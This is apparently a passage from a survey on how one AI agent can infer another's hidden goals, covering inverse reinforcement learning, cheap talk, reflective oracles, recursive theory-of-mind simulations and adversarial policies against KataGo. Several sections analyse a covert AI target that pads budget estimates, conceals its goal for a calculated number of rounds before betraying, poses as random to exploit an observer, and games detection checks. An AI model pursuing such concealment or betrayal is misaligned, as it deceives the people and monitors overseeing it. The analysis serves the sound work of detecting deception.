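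Many reward functions usually meet this condition, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it, because an agent that gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to act differently. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the observer a single reward function, but the true one may be different.

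In the budget case, suppose the target puts weight $w_q$ on each unit of quality and $w_r$ on each unit of revenue for its own company. Testing by that company adds 3 units of quality and 2 of revenue, and no testing adds neither. If at least one weight is positive and neither is negative, the target will ask for testing every time, so months of such requests won't show whether it cares about revenue.

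### Choosing more informative situations

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that doesn't matter from ambiguity that an observer can remove. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity. They also include the constant reward, which is the same in every state, because no experiment can rule it out.

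The other kind, experimental ambiguity, arises because the observed situation doesn't separate two goals that would lead to different choices elsewhere. An observer that can choose the situation can remove it. Suppose an outside firm offers $q$ units of quality, and the target's company would earn nothing from the deal. An optimal target keeps the work in its own company only if

$$3w_q + 2w_r \ge q\,w_q, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{w_r}{w_q} \ge \frac{q-3}{2}.$$

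If the target turns down a firm that offers 4 units, a unit of revenue is worth at least half as much to it as a unit of quality. If it accepts a firm that offers 5, a unit of revenue is worth no more to it than a unit of quality. Once the observer has an upper and a lower limit, each further offer can halve the range between them, so ten can narrow it to about a thousandth of its width.

Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions, it can recover the reward function, apart from the harmless differences, from a small, logarithmic number of environments. They also prove that if it must choose from a limited set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best it can do.

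These results depend on the target acting optimally. If the target turned down the better firm because it misread the quote, the observer would wrongly conclude that it cared about revenue.

### When the observer assumes nothing about rationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) asks what an observer can learn if it makes no assumption about how well the target chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote it about AI systems inferring what humans want, but their proofs use nothing specific to humans. They describe the target with an unknown reward function $R$ and an unknown planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the target's skill and biases. The observer tries to find $p$ and $R$, and it already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

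For any policy, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce it. They start with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

| How the target chooses | What it is rewarded for | Why it asks for testing after a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Asking earns 1 and anything else earns 0 |
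| It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 otherwise | Asking costs 1, and it always takes the worst option |
| It follows the policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | The policy tells it to ask |

The trick in the second row works for any pair. Suppose the correct pair is $(p, R)$, a target that wants revenue and pursues it fairly well, with a few quirks. Let $-p$ be a planner that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a target that hates revenue but plans as if it wanted revenue would behave in the same way. Every reward function fits the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores reward and follows that policy.

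Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify the correct pair either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. In any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few short instructions, such as one to find the largest number in a list, so these pairs are already about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity also can't distinguish the target that wants revenue from the one that hates it. This argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the correct pair the shortest program only if they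 already knew which pair was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than those in the table. If so, an observer that preferred simplicity would tend to reject the reasonable explanation. They argue that a full account of human planning has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument may not apply to every AI target, because a program that searches for the highest value of an explicit reward function has a short and reasonable description. A language model trained on human writing, however, may be as hard to describe as a person.

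An observer that can predict everything the target does may still need to know its goal in order to act on the target's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly this can go. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. For any policy $\pi$ that the observer adopts,

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

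Suppose the observer must choose one of two options for the target, and each is worth between −1 and 1. If it simply picks one, that option may be worth −1 and the other 1, which gives a regret of 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1. The theorem shows that hedging can't in general do better, so some reward function that fits the behaviour always leaves the observer with at least half the worst possible regret.

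This result applies most directly to an assistant that tries to give the target what it wants. The observer in the budget case is protecting its own project, so it loses by approving a bad request or refusing a good one. It would face the same difficulty if it wanted to design an offer the target would welcome. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all conceivable goals and doesn't show how likely that case is.

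People regularly judge each other's goals and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. An AI observer needs some as well. If it assumes that the target does better than chance at getting what it wants, it can reject the target that plans backwards. If it assumes that goals concern outcomes, such as money or working software, it can also reject a "goal" of doing whatever the policy does. A language model may pick up such assumptions from human writing, but those that work for people may not work for other language models.

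### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

The observer has to assume something about the target's rationality, so it matters how accurate that assumption must be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the three most common assumptions for an observer with unlimited data. The first is that the target is optimal. The second is that it usually picks the better option, with a reliability set by $\beta$ as in the Bayesian example, except that each action's value now includes its long-term consequences. The third is that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

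If the observer assumes the target is optimal and the target departs from optimality at all, the observer has no guarantee of identifying even which policies would be best for the target. With the assumption based on $\beta$, the observer can still identify the best policies as long as the target takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action more often than any other. The observer can recover the target's full ranking of policies, including which it would choose if its favourite were unavailable, only if the assumption is correct in everything except the value of $\beta$.

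An error in $\beta$ is harmless here because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so it affects only the scale of the inferred rewards. In the earlier Bayesian example, changing $\beta$ greatly changed how suspicious the observer was after one grab, because that observer had fixed the rewards for each goal in advance and had seen only one action. Skalse and Abate's observer knows the whole policy and can rescale the rewards.

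Systematic mistakes are more serious than random ones. Suppose a target wants only a successful project, but its training has made it so cautious that it always orders a second round of tests on code that has already passed. An observer that expects only occasional, random mistakes will infer that the target values the second round. If the second round's only effect is to bring in revenue for the target's company, the observer will conclude that the target wants revenue.

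The observer can also be wrong about how the world works. Suppose half of all tests find a bug. One target receives a reward of 1 for every test it runs, and another receives a reward of 2 only when a test finds a bug. Both expect a reward of 1 per test, so under all three assumptions they behave identically. If both then move to a project where only one test in ten finds a bug, the first still expects 1 per test, but the second expects only 0.2. If other work is worth 0.5 to each of them, the first keeps testing and the second stops. The observer couldn't have learned from the first project which target it was watching.

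Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the three assumptions, an inferred reward function may fail to carry over to an environment with different transition probabilities, even if the difference is tiny. For example, on top of its other rewards, a target might gain 1,000 for every bug found and lose 1,000 for every clean test. In the first project, where half of the tests find a bug, the two amounts cancel out and don't affect its behaviour. In a second project, where 51% do, they add 20 to the expected reward of each test and outweigh its other rewards. Few people would expect such a target, but its behaviour in the first project doesn't rule it out.

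The observer can make a similar error even if the environment stays the same, when it is wrong about the probabilities or the discount factor that the target uses. Skalse and Abate show that an arbitrarily small mistake about either can lead the observer to infer a reward function that is nearly unrelated to the true one. They find this surprising for the discount factor, which designers of reinforcement learning systems often choose somewhat arbitrarily.

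These are worst-case results, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), which also found that wrong assumptions about a person's rationality can cause large errors, but that more accurate assumptions reduced them. But Skalse and Abate's analysis covers only a single agent in a fixed environment. When agents interact, the observer's behaviour is part of the target's environment, so an observer that is wrong about what the target expects it to do can also misread the target's goal.

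### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer that can't identify the target's goal may still want to predict what the target will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an observer can learn about this from past behaviour. It assumes that the target acts as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and chooses whatever the model predicts will give it the most utility. It also assumes that the target is "grounded", so that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar environment. The observer sees those effects, including the utility the target receives, so it knows the target's goal and is missing only some of the target's beliefs about causes.

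Even this can leave the target's next decision undetermined. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. A blood pressure indicator equals 1 for 40% of patients. For each combination of indicator value and treatment, the table gives the share of all patients who have that value and would do well on that treatment.

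| Treatment | Indicator is 1 and patient does well | Indicator is 0 and patient does well | Total who do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 60% |

In this population the AI prefers treatment 1. Now suppose it has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug that sets everyone's indicator to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the table exactly. In the first, 80% of these patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the second, 40% would do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had the first model and treatment 0 if it had the second, and its past behaviour doesn't show which one it has.

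The two models can disagree because the indicator was 0 for 60% of the original patients, and the data don't show how those patients would respond if a drug changed it to 1. Anywhere from none to all of them might do well. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

The general bound makes the same comparison. Let $Y$ be the target's utility, between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be the condition that the change imposes on every case. If the target has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ exactly when there is another decision $d$ for which

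$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d}(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the least that $d$ could be worth in the new environment, and the right side is the most that $d^*$ could be worth. If the condition fails for every alternative, the observed data also fit a world model under which the target would choose $d^*$. No method could then rule out that choice without further information or assumptions.

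The bound is most useful when the new condition was already common. Suppose a client starts imposing tight deadlines on every project. On past projects with tight deadlines, the observer saw that the target's average utility was 0.95 with extra testing and 0.20 without. If 90% of past projects had tight deadlines, extra testing is worth at least 0.855 to the target and going without is worth at most 0.28, so the observer can be sure that the target will ask for extra testing. If only 40% had tight deadlines, the bounds are 0.38 and 0.68, and the observer can't be sure.

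The ranges narrow if the observer sees the target in several environments or knows more about the causes at work. But Bellot and colleagues prove that when a change is left unspecified, the observer can't rule out any decision the target might make, however much data it has on past behaviour. This would be the case if all anyone could tell the target was that blood pressure now depends on different factors.

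A hidden goal makes prediction even harder because the observer no longer knows the target's real utility. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own idea of health, which may differ from the outcome that doctors record. The observer wants to estimate how strongly the AI prefers one treatment to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, when every patient's indicator is 1. If the observer knows the AI's utility, the lower limits are −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 for the reverse. If the AI's idea of health agrees with a good recorded outcome at least 90% of the time, the limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both limits fall to −1, the same as without any observations of the AI.

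Even when the environment is familiar and the AI's utility is known, some questions about its motives remain open. One is whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI believes it is treating people unfairly. The observer also can't conclude from behaviour alone that the AI believes its decisions are even close to fair.

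### What an AI observer can learn beyond behaviour

In all of these results, the observer learns only from the target's behaviour. But an AI target is also software, so an observer that works for the same company, or has the other side's permission, might be able to read its code and prompt, or run copies of it.

Copies are most useful against experimental ambiguity. The observer can show a copy of the target an offer from an outside firm, record its choice, and repeat this at a hundred different prices, using a fresh copy each time. Unlike a person, a fresh copy doesn't remember the earlier tests. The observer can also try a planned change on copies first, to see how they act before the real target faces it. But these tests cover only the situations that the observer thinks of. They also can't separate the pairs of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which fit equally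 well even when the observer knows everything the target would do.

If the observer can write its own prompts for the copies, it can also measure how a goal affects behaviour. It could tell some copies to serve the project and others to maximise their company's revenue, then count how often each group asks for more testing. A Bayesian observer could use these frequencies, which would reflect the model's systematic mistakes, instead of assuming a value of $\beta$. This would address much of the problem Skalse and Abate describe, at least for the goals the observer tries. It wouldn't reveal a goal the observer left out, and a model may pursue a goal from its training differently from one in its prompt.

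The target's prompt can provide evidence that its behaviour can't. If the prompt tells the target to maximise revenue, the observer has a good reason to reject the theory that the target wants to minimise revenue but consistently chooses actions that raise it. This reasoning assumes that the model generally tries to follow its prompt. The observer can support that assumption with what it knows about how developers train such models, but not with the target's behaviour alone. The prompt may also show what the target has been told about prices, deadlines or the other agents, which makes the observer less likely to misjudge the target's beliefs. A prompt that mentions only the project is weaker evidence that the target has no other goal, because the target may have acquired one in training.

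How much the code reveals depends on the kind of agent. A conventional planning program may contain an explicit reward function and a search procedure, so a reader can check whether the procedure looks for the highest reward or the lowest. A language model has no labelled part for its own goal or for the goals of others. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only what behaviour can show, so it doesn't rule out finding a goal inside the network. Researchers would still have to decide what kind of internal structure counts as a goal, and audits of models with deliberately planted goals test how well they can find one in practice.

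Even with all this access, the observer may be unable to distinguish two goals that lead to different choices only in a situation it hasn't tested, such as a budget far larger than any the target has handled. The observer also has to assume that a copy behaves in a test as the target does in real use, which may not be true if the target can tell tests from real use and has something to hide.

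## Theory: agents that predict and deceive each other

So far, we have assumed that the target acts as it would if nobody were watching. A target that models the observer can also choose actions for the impression they make, so an action that would otherwise reveal its goal may hide it instead. The observer can try to correct for this, but the target may have anticipated the correction. Game theorists have found it hard even to describe two agents that predict each other correctly.

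### What talk can reveal

The simplest way to hide a goal is to lie about it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no resources to send and don't bind the sender to anything. *Cheap Talk* (1996), by the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, discusses when a listener has reason to believe such a message. A message is more credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. "The test server is down on Friday" usually meets this condition, since neither agent gains if the other schedules tests for that day. "I care only about the project" doesn't meet it, because a target that wants revenue would want the observer to believe it as much as a cooperative target would.

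In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. In the budget case, let $m$ be the share of the budget that testing needs. Only the target knows $m$, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The observer wants to spend $m$, the target wants it to spend $m + b$, and each loses the square of the difference between the share spent and the share it wants.

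Suppose $b$ is 0.1. If the observer took every figure literally, the target would add 0.1 to each one, so the observer can't trust exact figures, but it can trust vaguer messages. In the most informative equilibrium, the target says "low" when $m$ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the observer spends the average need in each case, 0.15 or 0.65. A target with $m = 0.3$ wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, even vague messages from the target convey nothing.

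In this model the observer knows $b$ and can discount what it hears. If the target's goal is hidden, the observer may believe that $b$ is 0. It will then take the figures literally, and the target will get its extra 0.1 nearly every time.

### Pooling and costly signals

Actions can mislead in the same way if the agent loses little by taking them. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated buyers whose choices showed a seller what they liked. Buyers that modelled the seller pretended to be interested in an item they didn't want, so that the seller would charge less for the one they wanted. Sellers that modelled such buyers learned to reinterpret or ignore their choices.

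Game theorists say that agents with different goals pool when they behave alike. If a covert target shows restraint exactly as often as a cooperative one, the two are pooling, so restraint is not evidence of which kind a target is.

To tell a covert target from a cooperative one, the observer needs a signal that the covert target expects to lose more by sending. Suppose the observer's trust is worth 10 to either target. The observer asks for a deposit of 30, which the target loses if an outside auditor concludes that it padded an estimate. The auditor catches 60% of padded estimates and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A cooperative target expects to lose 1.5 and accepts. A covert target that plans to pad its estimate expects to lose 18 and refuses. With these error rates, any deposit between about 17 and 200 separates the two. In the game Werewolf, a vote can similarly be more informative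 than talk because it has consequences for the player who casts it.

A patient covert target can also pay the deposit, submit honest estimates until the deposit is returned, and pad its estimates afterwards.

### How long a covert target will wait

A simple calculation shows when that patience pays. Suppose restraint costs the covert target $c$ per round, the amount it could have grabbed. After $n$ rounds it will have a chance to betray the observer for a gain of $V$, but only if the observer still trusts it. If later gains count as much as immediate ones, concealment pays whenever

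$$nc < V.$$

With $c = 1$ and $V = 20$, the target will conceal its goal for up to 19 rounds. The observer will learn nothing from its good conduct in those rounds, because a cooperative target would have behaved the same way. With $c = 5$, the target will wait only 3 rounds. If the opportunity is further off than that, the target does better to start grabbing at once, so early restraint is then good evidence that a target is cooperative.

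The observer can therefore learn more from good conduct that requires a covert target to give up more. It can also discourage waiting by limiting how much the target can gain from any single decision. If the target can gain at most 5 from a betrayal, a target with $c = 1$ will wait at most 4 rounds. But $c$ and $V$ depend on the hidden goal, and an observer that hasn't thought of the goal can't estimate them.

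The model omits several factors that could change how long the target waits. If the target values each round at only 90% of the one before, the limit for $c = 1$ falls from 19 rounds to 10, though the limit for $c = 5$ is still 3. If the opportunity has only an even chance of coming, $V$ is effectively halved and the target with $c = 1$ waits for at most 9 rounds. The observer's reaction to a grab could instead lengthen the wait. The formula assumes that a target that grabs openly can keep doing so every round. If one grab would end its access to the budget, the target gives up only that one grab by waiting, and it may be willing to wait much longer. The model also leaves out audits, staged temptations and slips by the target.

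### Agents that learn to predict each other

Two agents may each be learning to predict the other as they interact. Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem shows that Bayesian players in this situation can learn to predict play. Its main condition, which *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes as a "grain of truth", is that each agent's prior must give a positive probability to the policy the other agent actually follows. If this holds in an endlessly repeated game, and each agent does what is best given its beliefs, play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs.

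The condition is demanding because the other agent's policy is itself a best response to a prior over the first agent's possible policies. Each agent's prior must therefore include agents that reason from priors like its own.

Leike and colleagues give a small example in which this works. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown date, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. This is one of the policies each player considers possible, so both have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some point on. But if the players also consider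 tit for tat possible, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

#### Why matching pennies is harder

Suppose the target submits two invoices each week and pads one of them, and the observer has time to audit only one. The observer wins if it audits the padded invoice; otherwise the target wins. This is matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

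*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game to show that two programs can't always predict each other, even with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. Suppose neither program uses randomness and both predict perfectly. If the target is going to pad the first invoice, the observer will predict this and audit the first invoice. The target will predict the audit and pad the second invoice, which contradicts the starting assumption. Starting with the second invoice leads to the same contradiction. The programs can't solve this by running each other's code, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

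In game theory's usual solution, both players choose at random with equal probabilities. But an observer that expects the target to do this will win half the time whichever invoice it audits, so it gains nothing by randomising. It could just as well audit the first invoice every time, and a target that was learning would soon notice.

Several proofs show that the difficulty is general. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) found that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict a varied set of strategies, their own best responses fall outside that set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) studied players who are unsure of each other's payoffs, which is closer to the problem of hidden goals. They showed that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. A player has to act while it is learning, and its opponent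 may change plans in response, which spoils the prediction.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and $M$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

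The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite. A definite yes would make the program output 0, and a definite no would make it output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle's rules allow a random answer.

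An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the expected values of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time. The answer is yes if action 1 is better and no if action 0 is better.

In the invoice game, let $q$ be the probability that the target pads the first invoice. The observer wins with probability $q$ if it audits the first invoice and $1-q$ if it audits the second, so the formula reduces to $q$. If $q$ were above one half, the oracle's answers would make the observer always audit the first invoice and the target always pad the second, so $q$ would be 0. The only consistent value of $q$ is one half, and the same reasoning applies to the observer's choice. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that choose in this way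 always play a Nash equilibrium, using the oracle's random answers to randomize their choices.

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of policies large enough to meet the grain of truth condition. The set contains every policy an ordinary program could follow, as well as the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set. Each agent can therefore assign a positive probability to agents as sophisticated as itself.

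#### A grain of truth is not always enough

Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents can keep playing badly if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues based on matching pennies, the player that wants to match repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time. The second player could win more by playing tails whenever its opponent is about to play heads. But each player's prior makes it very probable that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever. Neither tests this belief, so neither learns that it is false.

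An observer could have a similar problem. If it is convinced that questioning an invoice would ruin the partnership, it will never ask, so it will never see how the target reacts.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again, so it sometimes tries actions that look bad under the hypothesis it considers most likely. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents do this, play approaches a Nash equilibrium in any game that a computer could run, even if the agents don't know the rules at the start. They add that the agents generally don't learn what would have happened in situations that never arise.

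#### Later results

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) supply a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and simply act on their Bayesian beliefs. They write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, concentrated on unknown games and did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to the original problem. They find it particularly surprising that such players end up in equilibria that involve chance, since nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires an agent to randomise.

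Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma may both cooperate, because each expects the other to decide as it does. Meulemans and colleagues say that their idealised agents achieve "infinite-order theory of mind", meaning that the agents' predictions of each other stay consistent at every level of predictions about predictions. They note that AI agents built on the same base model are similar in the relevant way. But in the budget case, two such agents might have different instructions. An observer that expected the target to behave as it would itself could then miss a hidden goal.

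#### Why this is not a practical method

These results all show that agents could hold consistent beliefs about each other, but not how to build such agents. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, though one can compute a series of approximations that eventually settles on the right answers. Nobody can tell at any point how close the approximations are. The procedure in the 2016 paper works through a list of possible questions, tries tables of answers and backtracks when a table is inconsistent. By the tenth question, there are about $10^{30}$ possible tables.

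The agents must also all use the same oracle. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium for the oracle to select, but many games have several, and agents using different oracles could expect different ones. Agents from competing companies don't share an oracle. The theorems also don't establish how soon the agents' predictions will become good, which matters if the target needs only one successful betrayal.

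### When the target reasons one level deeper

Real agents reason to a limited depth, and two agents may stop at different depths. Nitay Alon and his co-workers have studied such mismatches using simulated agents with the nested beliefs of interactive POMDPs. In Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, the agents play an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

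The agents differ in how many levels deep they reason. Each of the last three in the table assumes the other side reasons exactly one level below it, but also allows for a sender that makes random offers.

| Agent | What it believes about the other side | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sender | Nothing | It starts near 0 and raises its offer, up to a limit, when the receiver refuses |
| Basic receiver | The sender is simple or random | It refuses low offers from a simple sender to push them up, and accepts what it can get from a random one |
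| Strategic sender | The receiver is basic | It pretends to be random |
| Wary receiver | The sender is strategic or random | It looks for the pretence and makes demands of its own |

A target can exploit an observer's method of inference, as the strategic sender does. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. A simple sender would almost never start so high, so the basic receiver concludes that the offers are random and that refusing them would achieve nothing. The strategic sender then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will accept and stays there.

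The receiver sees the same low offer again and again but doesn't change its opinion of the sender. A random sender is as likely to produce any one sequence of offers as any other, so the repetition isn't evidence against randomness. The only other explanation the receiver considers is a simple sender, which the first offer already ruled out. In a closely related simulation in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), the strategic sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

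A target could do something similar with the budget. If some of its first few estimates were far too high and others far too low, the observer might decide that the target was bad at estimating and stop arguing. The target could then ask for too much every time.

### When the observer reasons too deeply

The wary receiver recognizes this trick. It also deceives senders by refusing low offers as though it were harder to please than it is, and so gets a larger share from some strategic senders than a basic receiver does.

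It does worse against senders that aren't trying to deceive. When the offers really are random, it takes about 5 rounds on average to recognise this, compared with about 2 for the basic receiver. It knows that a strategic sender would also try to look random, so it learns less from each odd offer. Some of this delay is reasonable, because an observer with more explanations to consider needs more evidence to choose between them.

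The wary receiver loses more when it misjudges the simple sender. It expects a strategic sender to open with a fairly high offer, so when the first offer is close to 0, it decides that the sender is random and accepts most offers from then on. A simple sender raises its offers only after a refusal, so the offers stay low and the receiver never learns that it could have had more. A basic receiver would have refused the low offers and done better.

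Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia in people, in which someone reads elaborate intentions into simple behaviour. The delay with random senders fits that description well. The mistake with simple senders looks more like helplessness, since the receiver ends up believing the other side has no intentions.

Both results depend on how deliberate the receiver thinks the sender's actions are. When the researchers made all the agents much more erratic, the wary receiver still didn't recognise random offers as random, but it mistook them for the clumsy choices of a fairly generous sender and didn't suspect a trick.

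The problem is partly that the wary receiver assumes the sender is exactly one level below it, so it doesn't consider simple senders. Alon and colleagues suggest that a receiver could consider all the lower levels at once, though this would take more computation. Such a receiver should be able to recognise a simple sender, so the results show that deep reasoning about minds can be harmful when it replaces simpler explanations, not that it is harmful in itself.

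### Noticing a deception without understanding it

An observer that can't reason as deeply as the target may still notice that something is wrong. The ℵ-IPOMDP model (ℵ is read "aleph") gives the basic receiver two extra checks and a threat.

The first check tests whether the sender's behaviour is typical of any sender the receiver knows about. For a random sender, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. It then compresses the real sequence for comparison. A long run of identical offers usually shrinks far more than random offers do, so the check detects the pattern that the receiver missed using Bayes' rule. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with what it should have earned from each kind of sender.

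If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it is facing something outside its model and refuses every offer from then on. These refusals hurt both sides, but a strategic sender can predict that going too far will trigger them.

In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender still deceived the receiver by pretending to be random, but it varied its offers and kept the receiver's total high enough to pass the checks for longer. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people rely on it for control.

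The threat can also hurt the receiver. With strict checks, the receiver sometimes mistook a truly random sender for a deceptive one and refused money it could have had. Under some settings, it earned less than half as much from a deceptive sender as it would have with no checks, because the game ended early. No single setting worked best against every kind of sender. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) describes the model as a way to prevent manipulation, but in these simulations it mostly limited how much the sender gained.

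In the budget case, the checks are probably more useful to the observer than the threat. A careless target should ask for too little about as often as it asks for too much, so ten excessive requests in a row would be suspicious even if the observer had no idea what the target wanted. The observer could then order an audit, which would harm an honest target much less than a permanent refusal. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing alarm with a measure of how well the behaviour fits.

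They also propose similar checks on the output of language models but haven't tested this. The receiver in their game has exact models of the senders it considers normal and can simulate each of them thousands of times. An observer of a language model would first need a comparably good account of how an honest language model behaves.

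## Experiments: do AI agents predict each other and act on the prediction?

In the game-theoretic models, an agent that predicts another agent always uses the prediction. Real programs may make no prediction, or make a good one and ignore it. Researchers have tested for both failures, but mostly by checking whether an agent can work out what another agent will do or knows. Few experiments require the agent to work out what the other agent wants.

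### Go programs that expect to face themselves

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, one of the best Go programs, is far stronger than any human and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and during training it predicts its opponent's replies with the same neural network that suggests its own moves. This works well when the opponent is a copy of KataGo, but other opponents may play differently.

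Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The attacker therefore had a model of its opponent, while KataGo had learned only from games against itself.

The most successful attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs could beat. In games it was about to lose, KataGo typically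 put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. Each defended program nearly always beat the original attacker, but new attackers beat all of them.

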